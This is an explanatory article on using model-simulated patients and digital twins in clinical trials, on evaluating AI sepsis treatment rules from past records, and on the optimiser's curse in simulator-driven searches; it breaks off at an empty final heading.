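A learned model that cannot predict a drug's effect may still predict fairly well how patients fare without the drug. A control group provides the same information, so it is a natural thing to simulate. If researchers keep a randomised control group, simulation can reduce the number of patients they need with little risk of a false positive. If they drop the control group, any error in the model becomes an error in the drug's measured effect, and the trial cannot reveal it.

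### Five levels of simulation

*Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (Yang, 2026) sorts the uses of simulated patients into five levels by how much of a trial's data a model generates. The data are each patient's characteristics at the start, the treatment, and the outcome.

| Level | What researchers observe | What the model supplies | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prognostic score | Everything | One predicted outcome per patient | Making a randomised comparison more precise |
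| 2. Response prediction | Everything up to today | Outcomes that patients have not reached yet | Deciding early whether to plan the next study |
| 3. Virtual control | The treated patients | How the same patients would have fared on the control treatment | Shrinking or dropping the control group |
| 4. Synthetic population | Published averages from another trial | Individual patient profiles that fit those averages | Comparing drugs that nobody has tested against each other |
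| 5. Fully synthetic trial | Nothing from the future trial | Patients and outcomes | Rehearsing a trial before enrolling anyone |

Higher levels in the table are not always riskier. Level 5 simulates everything, but companies mostly use it to choose the size and entry rules of a real trial, which can then expose their mistakes. China's drug regulator and three other government departments encouraged this use of simulation in June 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Digital Twins Push Into Clinical Trials, but Data, Regulation Hold the Key*. Level 3 simulates only one group, but a company that seeks approval without a real control group relies heavily on the model for a decision that could harm patients. Yang therefore points out that a model may suit Level 1 but not Level 3, even if its predictions are equally accurate in both.

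### Adjusting a randomised trial

The best-established method is at Level 1. It is called prognostic covariate adjustment, or PROCOVA, and comes from the company Unlearn.AI. Modellers train a model on control patients from past trials and then fix it. For each patient in the new trial, the model uses measurements taken before treatment to predict how she would fare on the control treatment. When the trial ends, statisticians fit the equation

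outcome = *a* + *τ* × treatment + *b* × predicted outcome + noise

where treatment is 1 for the drug and 0 for the control, and *τ* is the effect of the drug.

Patients' outcomes vary partly because some were sicker at the start, and this variation can hide a small drug effect. The predictions account for some of this variation. If the correlation between predicted and real outcomes is *ρ*, the variance of the estimated effect is multiplied by about 1 − *ρ*². A correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by about 25%, so 300 patients provide as much precision as 400 would without the predictions. A correlation of 0.3 reduces the number of patients needed by only 9%.

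Poor predictions don't bias the result, because random assignment gives both groups the same predictions on average. If the predictions are useless, the fitted value of *b* will be close to zero and the result will be almost the same as without them. If every prediction is 2 points too low, the error is the same in both groups and cancels out. But a company that enrols fewer patients because it expects good predictions may end up with a trial too small to detect a real benefit if the predictions turn out to be poor.

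#### The European opinion

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepted the method in its *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022). The opinion covers Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials with continuous outcomes, such as a score on a memory test, but not yes-or-no outcomes such as survival. The model must not use data from the trial. A company may enrol fewer patients if its calculation allows for predictions being worse than expected, and if enough patients remain for other purposes, such as detecting side effects.

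Trial designers can allow for worse predictions by multiplying the measured correlation by a deflation factor. Unlearn.AI suggested a factor close to 1 for a model that has passed extensive tests on outside data, and about 0.5 for one that its developers built and tested on the same data. With a measured correlation of 0.5, a factor of 0.9 reduces the saving from 25% to 20%, and a factor of 0.5 reduces it to 6%. The EMA welcomed such rules of thumb but warned that they don't cover every uncertainty.

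The agency also wants companies to show that PROCOVA improves on ordinary adjustment, in which statisticians put a few measurements, such as the severity of disease at the start, directly into the equation. If severity alone has a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome, ordinary adjustment already reduces the number of patients needed by 16%, and PROCOVA increases that reduction only to 25%. The agency declined to endorse any procedure for building the prediction model, because it could not know in advance whether outcomes would be predictable in every disease.

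#### How much it saves in practice

Researchers have since piloted PROCOVA in trials for Alzheimer's disease and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, according to *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025). Smith, Fakhouri and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence Models to Reduce Sample Sizes*, most of whom work for Unlearn.AI, report how much one model reduced the variance in completed Alzheimer's trials. These are the figures for changes over 18 months:

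| Trial | Rating of thinking and daily function (CDR-SB) | Test of thinking (ADAS-Cog) |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 2 trial, early disease | 15.9% | 4.5% |
| Study A, more advanced disease | 14.0% | 1.8% |
| Study B, more advanced disease | 9.5% | 12.4% |

The best of these figures corresponds to a correlation of only 0.4. For a hypothetical Phase 3 trial of 1,000 patients, Smith and colleagues consider a 10% cut justified. The company could enrol 900 patients, or keep all 500 treated patients and reduce the control group from 500 to about 410. The trial is designed for 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size. With 900 patients, power would stay above 86% even if the predictions were worthless.

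However, the proposed trial has to succeed on both measures, and in the early-disease trial the model reduced the variance of the thinking test by only 4.5%. With the same reduction, 900 patients would give about 88% power on that test. The loss of power is small, but the evidence on the thinking test only supports cutting the number of patients by less than 10%.

Smith and colleagues rate the decision consequence as low, because a mistake would make the trial less likely to succeed but would not make a useless drug look effective. That is fair as far as safety goes, but patients would lose out as well as the company. They would have given their time to an inconclusive trial, and a useful drug might never reach the market. A company can reduce this risk by checking partway through the trial how accurate the predictions are, without revealing who received the drug, and enrolling more patients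 if necessary.

### When the model's error becomes the result

In a trial with no control group, researchers can subtract each treated patient's predicted outcome from her real one and average the differences:

estimated effect = average of (real outcome − predicted outcome without the drug)

If the predictions are too low by *b* points on average, the estimated effect is the true effect plus *b*. Suppose a drug does nothing, higher scores mean better health, and the model's predictions are 2 points too low. The differences between real and predicted outcomes have a standard deviation of 10. With 100 patients, the standard error of the average is 10/√100, or 1, so the bias is two standard errors, slightly more than the 1.96 that statisticians usually require for significance. The chance of a significant result is then:

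| Patients treated | Unbiased model | Model biased by 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5% | 17% |
| 100 | 5% | 52% |
| 400 | 5% | 98% |

Almost all of the significant results in the last column would favour the drug. Enrolling more patients makes the company more likely to mistake the model's error for a benefit, because a larger trial measures that error more precisely.

Bias in the model can also make a new treatment look as good as the old one when it is worse. Suppose the cancer drug controls 80% of tumours on the old three-weekly schedule and 75% on the new six-weekly one. If the model predicts 75% for the old schedule, the two schedules will look equally good.

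A bias of 2 points could easily arise if care has improved since the modellers collected their data, if the new trial enrols different kinds of patients, or if doctors now score the outcome differently. Testing the model on other patients from the same period as the data would not reveal this bias, because those patients received the same older care. Comparing the model with real control patients in the new trial would reveal it, but measuring the bias to within 1 point takes about 380 of them, roughly as many as the company had hoped to avoid enrolling.

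As a compromise, a trial can keep a smaller control group and add virtual patients to it. If the real and virtual controls count equally, the model's 2-point error shifts the result by only 1 point. Comparing the two sets of controls would also reveal a very large error in the model.

### Correcting the model with past patients

Bertolini, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twins as Synthetic Controls in Single-Arm Trials*, recommend a way to remove some of this bias. The researchers, all from Unlearn.AI, combine a prediction model with an established statistical method called augmented inverse probability weighting. It needs records of individual past patients who did not take the drug. With *Y* for the real outcome, *m*(*X*) for the predicted outcome of a patient with characteristics *X*, and *n* for the number of treated patients, the estimate is

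effect = (1/*n*) Σ(treated) [*Y* − *m*(*X*)] − (1/*n*) Σ(past) *w*(*X*) [*Y* − *m*(*X*)]

The first part is the simple comparison described earlier. The second estimates the model's average error from past patients and subtracts it. The weight *w*(*X*) is *e*/(1 − *e*), where *e* is the probability that a patient with characteristics *X* belongs to the trial rather than to the historical group. Past patients who resemble those in the trial therefore count for more.

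Suppose the model's predictions are 5 points too low for frail patients and correct for robust ones. The trial has 60 frail patients and 40 robust ones, so the simple comparison is biased by 0.6 × 5, or 3 points. The historical group has 100 frail patients and 300 robust ones. Its unweighted average error is only 1.25 points, so subtracting that would correct too little. The formula gives each frail past patient a weight of 60/100 and each robust one a weight of 40/300. The weighted average error is (100 × 0.6 × 5)/100, or 3 points, and subtracting it removes the bias.

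Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because, with enough data, it gives the right answer if either the prediction model or the weights are right. If the predictions are right, the past errors average zero, so bad weights do little harm. The example shows the other case, in which the right weights correct bad predictions.

But the method still assumes that, without the drug, the trial's patients would have fared the same as past patients with the same recorded characteristics. If better care has improved outcomes by 2 points since then, a model that fits the past patients perfectly has no error to subtract, and the whole 2-point bias remains. The method also can't remove the bias that arises if trial volunteers are healthier than past patients in ways that nobody recorded. The method also needs past patients similar to every kind of patient in the trial.

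#### A test on two failed drugs

Bertolini and colleagues tested the method on two completed randomised trials of drugs that had shown no benefit, one in about 300 people with ALS and the other in about 600 people with Huntington's disease, an inherited disease that destroys brain cells. They compared the control group and the treated group separately with outside data, as if each were its own trial. The correct effect was zero for the control groups, and for the treated groups they took it to be the effect measured in the original trial.

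In ALS, the combined method's average error was 6% of a standard deviation, compared with 11% for the alternatives. In Huntington's disease its average error was 14%, about the same as for the prediction model alone, while methods that only matched or weighted past patients had errors of 20–23%. On the scale of the earlier example, 14% of a standard deviation is 1.4 points. Some of this error is due to chance, and most of the confidence intervals included zero. But an error of 1.4 points is too large to ignore if a drug's expected benefit is only 2 or 3 points.

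Simulated patients are attractive because they let a trial recruit fewer people. In the two diseases, differences between the historical and trial patients meant that each past patient provided only 0.2 to 0.6 times as much statistical information as a well-matched one. At those rates, and assuming no bias, a trial with no control group that drew on 1,000 past patients would need between 120 and 200 people to match the precision of a randomised trial of 400.

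### Rare and fatal diseases

Doing without a control group is easiest to justify when a disease is rare, fatal and predictable. There may be too few patients for two groups, and parents may refuse to let a dying child receive a placebo. A 2-point bias hardly matters if nearly all untreated patients lose 20 points in a year and treated patients lose none, but it could account for most of the apparent benefit of a drug expected to prevent a 3-point loss.

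The model is also harder to build for a rare disease. Chen Huan, founder of a medical modelling company, told Yicai Global that a shortage of patients creates the need for digital twins but leaves too little data to train them. He thinks the technology is not yet ready for rare diseases or cancer. Alzheimer's, Parkinson's and Huntington's diseases suit it better because they progress continuously and researchers have many records of past patients.

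FDA regulations allow a company to compare treated patients with past ones, but usually only in special circumstances, such as when a disease has high and predictable mortality or when a drug's effect is obvious, as with general anaesthetics. In November 2025, the FDA approved a treatment for thymidine kinase 2 deficiency, a very rare inherited muscle-wasting disease, based on a comparison of survival between treated patients and untreated patients from outside the trials.

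The FDA also has draft guidance on external controls, meaning any comparison group from outside the trial. According to Bertolini and colleagues, it calls for companies to choose their data sources, selection rules, outcome measures and analysis in advance, and to test how much the result depends on those choices. It also calls for them to define "time zero", the point from which they measure each patient's follow-up time. If they count survival from surgery for treated patients but from diagnosis for untreated ones, the treated group includes only people who lived long enough to have surgery, and the two survival times are not comparable.

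### A gene therapy with two answers

A closely watched recent case is AMT-130, a gene therapy for Huntington's disease that surgeons deliver into the brain. The company uniQure compared treated patients with matched people from Enroll-HD, an observational study. No model generated these external controls' outcomes, but the comparison has the same weakness as a virtual control. The US trial randomised ten people to sham surgery, but four of them received the therapy after about a year (uniQure, 2026), so the group could not provide a three-year comparison.

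In September 2025, uniQure reported that patients on the high dose had declined more slowly over three years than their matched controls. HDBuzz's *AMT-130 at Four Years* reports that the FDA appeared to change its position on the trial's design and measures in March 2026, then agreed in June that the three-year data could be the main basis for an application for accelerated approval. Bell (2026), in *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA*, noted that this reversal followed the departures of Makary and another senior official, Vinay Prasad. The three-year data were the same throughout, so the agency's view of them had probably changed.

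In September 2026, uniQure (2026) reported that over four years 12 high-dose patients had lost an average of 0.90 points on a combined scale of movement, thinking and daily function, while the controls had lost 1.61. Decline was 44% slower, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.144). When the company compared the same patients with controls from an older version of the Enroll-HD data, decline was 54% slower and the difference was nominally significant (*p* = 0.041). These figures imply that the older controls had lost about 1.9 points, so updating the control group was enough to make the result no longer nominally significant.

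The company blames missing data. By the fourth year, 53% of the control data were missing, and people who left the study had been declining faster than those who stayed. The pattern of decline among controls partly supports this explanation. They had lost 1.39 points by the third year and only 0.22 more by the fourth, although Huntington's disease does not normally slow down. But uniQure ran the comparison with the older controls after the main analysis, and the treated patients' average loss also grew, from 0.28 points at three years to 0.90 at four. The three-year average includes three more patients, so the two are not exactly comparable.

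Comparing doses within the trials avoids using the external controls. After four years, 12 low-dose patients had lost 1.94 points and the 12 high-dose patients had lost 0.91. This suggests that the high dose works, but the groups are very small and combine patients from a randomised study and a non-randomised one.

The FDA has accepted the application for review and aims to decide by 1 May 2027, according to HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*. uniQure is preparing a three-year trial of about 200 people, a third of whom will receive standard care as a control group.

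## Can an AI's treatment rule be judged from past patient records?

Past records can help researchers choose which treatment rule to test in a trial, but they can rarely show that a rule would save lives unless the rule is close to what doctors already do. AMT-130 is a single treatment, so uniQure could compare patients who had it with patients who did not. But a treatment rule guides many decisions, and hardly any past patients may have had doctors who happened to follow it at every step.

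Sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, is the standard example. Doctors in intensive care treat it with fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, and adjust both every few hours. An AI system can learn a rule for these doses from thousands of patients' records. A hospital would want to know how many patients would survive under the rule, but the records show only what happened under doctors' choices. Researchers call a treatment rule a "policy", and they call estimating its results from records of other treatment choices "off-policy evaluation".

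### Weighting past patients

Importance sampling estimates a rule's results from the patients whom doctors treated as the rule would have. Each patient gets a weight, which is a product over all the decisions in her treatment:

*w* = Π [probability that the rule makes this choice / probability that doctors make this choice]

With *Y* equal to 1 if a patient survived and 0 if she died, the estimate for *N* patients is

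survival under the rule = (1/*N*) Σ *wY*

Suppose each patient's treatment involves ten decisions, the rule recommends one option at each, and doctors agree with it half the time. The chance of agreement on all ten is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. Out of 10,000 patients, about 10 match the rule throughout. Each of them has a weight of 1,024, and the other 9,990 have a weight of zero. If 8 of the 10 survived, the estimated survival rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%.

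The number of matching patients depends heavily on how different the rule is and how long treatment lasts. If agreement at one decision doesn't affect agreement at the next, then out of 10,000 patients:

| How often doctors agree with the rule | Matches over 10 decisions | Matches over 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.01 |
| 70% | 282 | 8 |
| 90% | 3,487 | 1,216 |

When weights are unequal, researchers calculate the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*². For ten patients with equal weights, it is 10. If one of them has 90% of the total weight, it falls to 1.2.

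Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, learned a sepsis treatment rule from intensive care records and tried to evaluate it on 3,855 other patients. On average, only 25 of them had been treated as the rule recommended throughout their stay. Those patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods compared with 13 for all patients, because a short stay gives doctors fewer chances to depart from the rule. Even when the rule was always to make the doctors' most common choice, only 167 patients had been treated that way throughout.

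The number of matches also varies by chance. If 15 patients matched in the earlier example instead of 10, and 12 survived, the formula would give an impossible survival rate of 12 × 1,024/10,000, or 123%. Weighted importance sampling avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by *N*, which gives 12/15, or 80%. The estimate varies less but is somewhat biased when few patients match.

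That bias can make withholding treatment look best. Suppose 500 patients are mildly ill and 500 severely ill. Doctors give drugs to half of the mild cases and all of the severe ones. Survival is 95% among the mildly ill and 60% among the severely ill, or 77.5% overall. Only 250 patients, all mildly ill, match a rule of never giving drugs. If 95% of them survive, weighted importance sampling estimates the rule's survival rate at 95%, although nobody knows how the severely ill would fare without drugs. One warning sign is that the weights, 2 for each of the 250 patients, add up to 500 instead of roughly 1,000. In real patient records, Gottesman and colleagues found that never treating anyone scored higher than both the doctors and the learned rule.

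### Predicting outcomes instead

Researchers can use far more of the records if they fit a model of the outcomes. In fitted Q-evaluation, they start with the last decision and predict survival from the patient's condition and the treatment she received. They use this prediction to score each patient as if the rule had made the last choice, then predict that score from the condition and treatment one step earlier, and continue back to the first decision. A patient whose doctor departed from the rule once still provides data on the other decisions. If there are 10,000 patients and doctors agree with the rule half the time at each step, about 5,000 patients at each step received the treatment the rule would have chosen.

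Because the method joins pieces of different patients' histories, the recorded condition has to include everything in a patient's past that affects what happens next. The predictions also have to be accurate for choices that doctors seldom made. Gottesman and colleagues show that a fitted model can fail badly. They scored survival as +100 and death as −100, and reduced the score by 5% for each four-hour period. With an average stay of 13 periods, saving every patient would score about 51. Their model of patients' progress gave the learned rule about 70. Even if every patient survived, they would have to leave in about half the usual time to reach that score.

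A doubly robust estimate combines the two methods, much as Bertolini and colleagues used past patients to correct a prediction model. For a single decision, with *Q* for predicted survival, it is

average of [*Q*(rule's choice) + *w* × (*Y* − *Q*(doctor's choice))]

Suppose the model predicts 90% survival for everyone. Doctors agreed with the rule for half of the patients, so each of those patients has a weight of 2, and 80% of them survived. The correction is 0.5 × 2 × (0.8 − 0.9), or −0.1, which lowers the estimate from 90% to 80%. For a series of decisions, researchers apply a correction at each one. As before, either the predictions or the weights must be right.

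With few matching patients, the correction is too noisy to remove much of the model's error. Gottesman and colleagues found that a doubly robust estimate favoured their learned rule over the doctors' decisions, but weighting without a model showed no such advantage. They concluded that the doubly robust estimate still contained the model's bias in favour of the rule.

#### What doctors saw but didn't record

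All three methods assume that the records include every factor that affected both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes. Suppose 1,000 patients look identical in the records, but doctors can see that 500 are deteriorating. Whatever the dose, 40% of the deteriorating patients die, compared with 10% of the others. If doctors give a high dose to 80% of the deteriorating patients and 20% of the others, 34% of the high-dose patients die, compared with 16% of the rest. The high dose therefore looks harmful in the records, even though it has no effect on deaths.

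The low-dose group then contains 100 deteriorating patients and 400 others. Of these 500 patients, 80 die, or 16%. Importance sampling therefore predicts 16% mortality if everyone gets the low dose. A fitted model predicts the same, and the doubly robust correction is zero, so that method also gives 16%. But 25% would actually die, as before. The three methods' agreement doesn't show that the prediction is right, because they all use the same incomplete records. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can establish that the records are complete, so researchers have to ask doctors what they base their decisions on.

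### The AI Clinician

In 2018, a team led by Matthieu Komorowski of Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, the best-known rule for treating sepsis. The team used reinforcement learning, which looks for the series of choices that leads to the best final result. They divided the records of 17,083 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital into four-hour periods and sorted patients' conditions into 750 groups. For each group, the rule recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The team built 500 versions of the rule, chose one using weighted importance sampling, and tested it on 79,073 stays at other US hospitals.

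Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* reported that the AI system matched or beat the doctors' decisions 98% of the time. That figure is an estimate, because patient records don't show how a patient would have done after a different decision.

The rule scored 84.5 in the second set of hospitals and the doctors scored 56.9, on a scale from −100 if everyone dies to +100 if everyone lives. The rule's score implies that at most about 8% of patients would die under it, while 16% actually did. Better dosing may save lives, but more than halving deaths would be extraordinary. The developers later noted that randomised trials of different blood-pressure targets in sepsis had found no difference in mortality.

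The team also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were closest to those the rule recommended. In their own data, Gottesman and colleagues found almost the same pattern for a rule that chose doses at random and for one that never gave the drugs. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so almost any rule that usually recommends low doses will produce this pattern. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports a similar association for another learned rule, checked on nearly 11,000 patients, which calls for the same caution.

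#### The critics and the reply

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that never giving drugs had outscored the doctors in most of the 500 versions. They also argued that the evaluation favored the AI Clinician in difficult cases, because if a patient died despite aggressive treatment that the rule would not have recommended, the death counted against the doctors but hardly at all against the rule. Their own version, trained on 5,366 patients, recommended no treatment for hours while one patient's blood pressure was dangerously low.

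In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the score for never giving drugs reflected only the healthiest patients. They argued that if the same bias had affected the AI Clinician, it would mostly have recommended no drugs, but it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. This argument is inconclusive because the team learned the rule with one method and scored it with another, so a bias in the scoring need not affect the recommended doses. Their criticism of the attempted reproduction was stronger, because the reproduction used a different model and a much smaller group of patients, and one patient's chart can't show how a rule performs overall.

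Komorowski and colleagues also reported that their model's simulation of the doctors' own treatment predicted 22.47% mortality, close to the actual 22.5%. But they had fitted the model to records of that treatment, so the match is closer to calibration than to validation, and it is no evidence of how a different rule would perform.

The developers added that in 513 of the 750 groups, more than 5% of patients had received the treatment the rule recommended. In those groups, the rule recommends treatments doctors already use, but it is still hard to evaluate. If doctors choose the recommended treatment 5% of the time at each step, only one patient in 8,000 will have received it three times in a row. The developers agreed that the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and needed testing in real time.

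### Evaluations since 2019

Newer learning methods have not solved the shortage of matching patients. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) describes AI Clinician II, a successor that scored higher than both the doctors and the original system on weighted and doubly robust estimates. Its developers capped patients' weights at ten billion, which suggests how unequal such weights can become.

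Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, used a language model to propose sepsis treatments. Weighting the records of 500 test patients gave an effective sample size of 1.9, with two-thirds of the total weight on a single patient. Lee et al. also used fitted Q-evaluation, which doesn't depend on those weights, so they treat the effective sample size as context and don't judge their estimate by it. But with an effective sample size this small, weighting can't provide a useful check on the fitted model.

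The benefit estimated by a fitted model can mostly disappear after adjusting for patients' initial condition. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, learned rules for preventing blood clots from the records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. The effective sample size was only about 94, so Rhee relied on fitted Q-evaluation. With an outcome score that combined later disability with early deterioration, one rule appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101, a tiny but statistically significant gain (*p* = 0.0002). Rhee then subtracted the part of the score that patients' initial condition predicted, and the gain fell to 0.0025, which was not significant (*p* = 0.29). This subtraction can also remove part of a real benefit, but Rhee estimated that loss at no more than about 27%, far less than the 75% drop in the gain.

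An average can also hide the patients for whom a rule does worst. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a sepsis system on 6,928 past patients. The system's recommendations scored better than the doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases, where doctors most need help. Both results came from weighted importance sampling, so they share its weaknesses.

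The researchers then asked 228 US critical care physicians to make six complex decisions. Those who saw the system's simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, whereas always following the advice would have led them to it 31.8% of the time. An evaluation from records usually assumes that doctors will follow the rule, so it can't predict the results of a system whose advice they are free to reject.

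### Tests in hospitals

Few learned rules have been tried on patients. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies that learned rules from existing data. Only three tested them in a prospective human trial, two used a simulator, and the other 45 relied entirely on past records. One of the three human trials concerned insulin, which suits this approach because glucose readings show within hours whether a dose was right. In sepsis, researchers may have to wait until the end of a long series of treatment decisions to learn whether the patient survived.

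The AI Clinician's developers went on to test it in hospitals. According to a trial description on the website Syfrah, they first ran the system in "shadow mode", showing its recommendations to off-duty doctors who were not treating the patients. The next study, XP2, was designed to run it in real time at the bedside in four British intensive care units. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* lists 64 participants, including both doctors and patients. XP2's results do not seem to have been published.

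A study of that size can reveal software faults and show whether doctors find the advice reasonable, but it is too small to show whether the advice saves lives. A randomised trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 18%.

### Comparing records with a simulator

Researchers can run the rule itself in a patient simulator, including choices that doctors seldom make. They don't need to find past patients whose treatment matched the rule, and because the rule chooses each dose, doctors' unrecorded reasons don't affect the choice. But the results depend on whether the simulator responds to each dose as a real patient would.

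Researchers can also use a simulator to test the methods based on records, by comparing an estimate with what happens to the virtual patients. Frost and colleagues did this with 30 virtual patients from the UVA/Padova diabetes simulator, which the FDA accepted in place of animal tests. A computer program acted as the doctor and produced a set of treatment records. The researchers learned new insulin rules from these records, used fitted Q-evaluation to predict how well the rules would perform, and then ran them in the simulator.

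The predictions were reasonably accurate when the records kept the original timing of each decision. When the researchers averaged the data over two- or four-hour periods, the method predicted that the rules would perform 1.5 to 3 times as well as the original treatment. The rules actually did no better, and those learned from four-hour periods did worse. Of the 50 studies in the review, 43 used data regrouped into regular intervals.

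This supports one of Jeter and colleagues' objections to the AI Clinician. Within four hours, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can give a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. The averaged record may then show a patient with normal blood pressure receiving the drug for no apparent reason. Frost and colleagues found a related problem in real intensive care records, where regrouping the data made more than 70% of the insulin changes that followed an abnormal glucose reading appear to come before it.

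The accurate predictions in this experiment are a best case, however, because real doctors often choose doses for reasons that aren't in the records. The simulated doctor was a program that chose doses using only the recorded measurements.

Agreement between patient records and a simulator is weak evidence unless the two can be wrong for different reasons. If researchers build the simulator from the same hospital records, as the AI Clinician's team did, it can contain the same confounding. A simulator based on physiology and separate experiments gives a more independent check. Building one for sepsis would be hard because it would have to represent the infection, the circulation and several failing organs. Even the ventilator model described earlier still lacks some basic checks.

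The estimates must also be precise enough to reveal a disagreement between the simulator and the patient records. If the records of ten matching patients are consistent with any survival rate from 44% to 97%, they agree with a simulator that predicts 60% and with one that predicts 90%. Disagreement is easier to interpret, because either the simulator or the estimate from the records must be wrong, or both, and researchers should find out which before they give the rule to patients.

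Researchers could test both methods on a question that randomised trials have already addressed. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, reports that recent trials favour neither generous nor restrictive early fluids. If a set of hospital records or a simulator indicated that restricting fluids halved deaths, researchers would have good reason to distrust predictions from that source about a new rule. If both reproduced the trials' results, their agreement about a rule that made similar changes to fluids would be some evidence that their prediction was right. The evidence would be much weaker for a rule that also changed when patients received vasopressors, because the fluid trials did not test that.

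## What goes wrong when an AI searches for what scores best in the model?

The proposal that scores highest in a model usually performs worse than its score predicts. A high score can come from a good proposal or from a model error that favours it, and a search for high scores finds both. The search can also lead to proposals unlike any the modellers have tested, where the model's errors are larger. The AI Clinician's developers ran a small search when they built 500 versions of their sepsis treatment rule and kept the one with the best estimated results. An AI system with a fast simulator can compare millions of proposals.

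### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a model's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, so it overestimates candidates as often as it underestimates them. If all the candidates are equally good, the one with the highest score is the one with the most favourable error. On average, the model overestimates the top scorer among 10 candidates by about 1.5 standard deviations, among 1,000 by 3.2 and among a million by 4.9. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

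The old three-weekly schedule of the cancer drug controls 80% of tumours. Suppose an AI system uses a simulator to look for a better one among 1,000 schedules that would each control only 70%. The simulator has no overall bias, but its errors have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The highest-scoring schedule will appear to control about 83%, so the company would replace the old schedule with one that is 10 points worse.

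Similar schedules have correlated errors, which makes the problem smaller. Schedules with gaps of 42 and 43 days would have almost the same error, so a million such schedules might count as only a few dozen independent ones.

Real trials have the same problem when they compare several treatments, and *Valuing Winners* (2026) discusses when to correct for it. But if a trial compares three equally effective treatments, the one with the best result looks better than it is by only 0.85 standard errors on average.

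### Correcting the winner's score

In practice some schedules are better than others. Suppose their true control rates average 70% with a standard deviation of 3 points. Adding the simulator's errors gives scores with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²), or 5 points. Only 3²/5², or 36%, of the variance in the scores reflects real differences, so the best estimate is

true rate = 70 + 0.36 × (score − 70)

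Statisticians call this correction shrinkage, because it pulls extreme scores back towards the average. It gives these results:

| Schedules searched | Best score if all truly control 70% | Best score if true rates vary | Expected true rate of that schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76% | 78% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 86% | 76% |
| 1,000,000 | 89% | 94% | 79% |

A wider search still finds better schedules, but the winning score rises much faster than the true rate. Even the highest-scoring of a million schedules would probably be slightly worse than the old one.

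Shrinkage can also change which schedule ranks first. Suppose a schedule close to the existing data scores 78% with an error of 2 points, and a more unusual one scores 86% with an error of 6. The formula keeps 69% of the first schedule's advantage over the average and only 20% of the second's. The corrected rates are 75.5% and 73.2%, so the company should prefer the first.

Comparing proposals one at a time doesn't avoid the problem if the company keeps only those that seem to help. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the formula for a change that does as much harm as the typical error in estimating its effect. If a change lowers tumour control by 4 points and the typical error is also 4 points, the change has a 16% chance of looking like an improvement. When it does, the model's estimate is too high by about 6 points on average.

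### Searching beyond the tested range

These calculations assume that errors are equally large everywhere and follow a bell curve. Modellers usually measure these errors on typical candidates, but a search looks for exceptional ones.

*Active Learning Enables Generation of Molecules that Advance the Known Pareto Front* (2025) describes a learned model that accurately predicted the density and energy content of molecules held back from its training data. The model failed on new molecules that researchers had generated with its help and checked with quantum-chemical calculations. Larger training sets and more advanced models did not fix this, but retraining on the new kinds of molecules reduced the errors.

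Rare, large errors are especially harmful in a big search. In docking, a program calculates how well each molecule in a digital library fits a site on a protein. *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* (Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet, 2023) reports that after a search of 1.3 billion molecules, over 98 of the top 100 had hydrogen atoms in the wrong places. If such an error gives an excellent score to one molecule in 100,000, a library of a million contains about 10 of these molecules, but a library of a billion contains about 10,000, more than enough to fill the top 100. Checks on a few thousand ordinary molecules would probably miss the error.

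A model's error rate on random candidates, even in a large sample, can be a poor guide to its error on the candidate it scores highest. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, studied models that predict which settings will make a machine-learning program work best. The researchers had trained the program with every combination of settings, so they knew how well each one worked. Two versions of the same simple model each seriously overrated about 25% of random candidates. When each version was used to pick the candidate it scored highest out of 1,000, one version's pick was never seriously overrated and the other's always was.

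Conformal intervals had a similar weakness. Ma and Zhao used them to set a lower limit on each candidate's true value. This limit was supposed to be wrong at most 20% of the time. It was reliable for random candidates, but in some tests it was wrong for up to 99% of the selected ones.

### Scores beside real results

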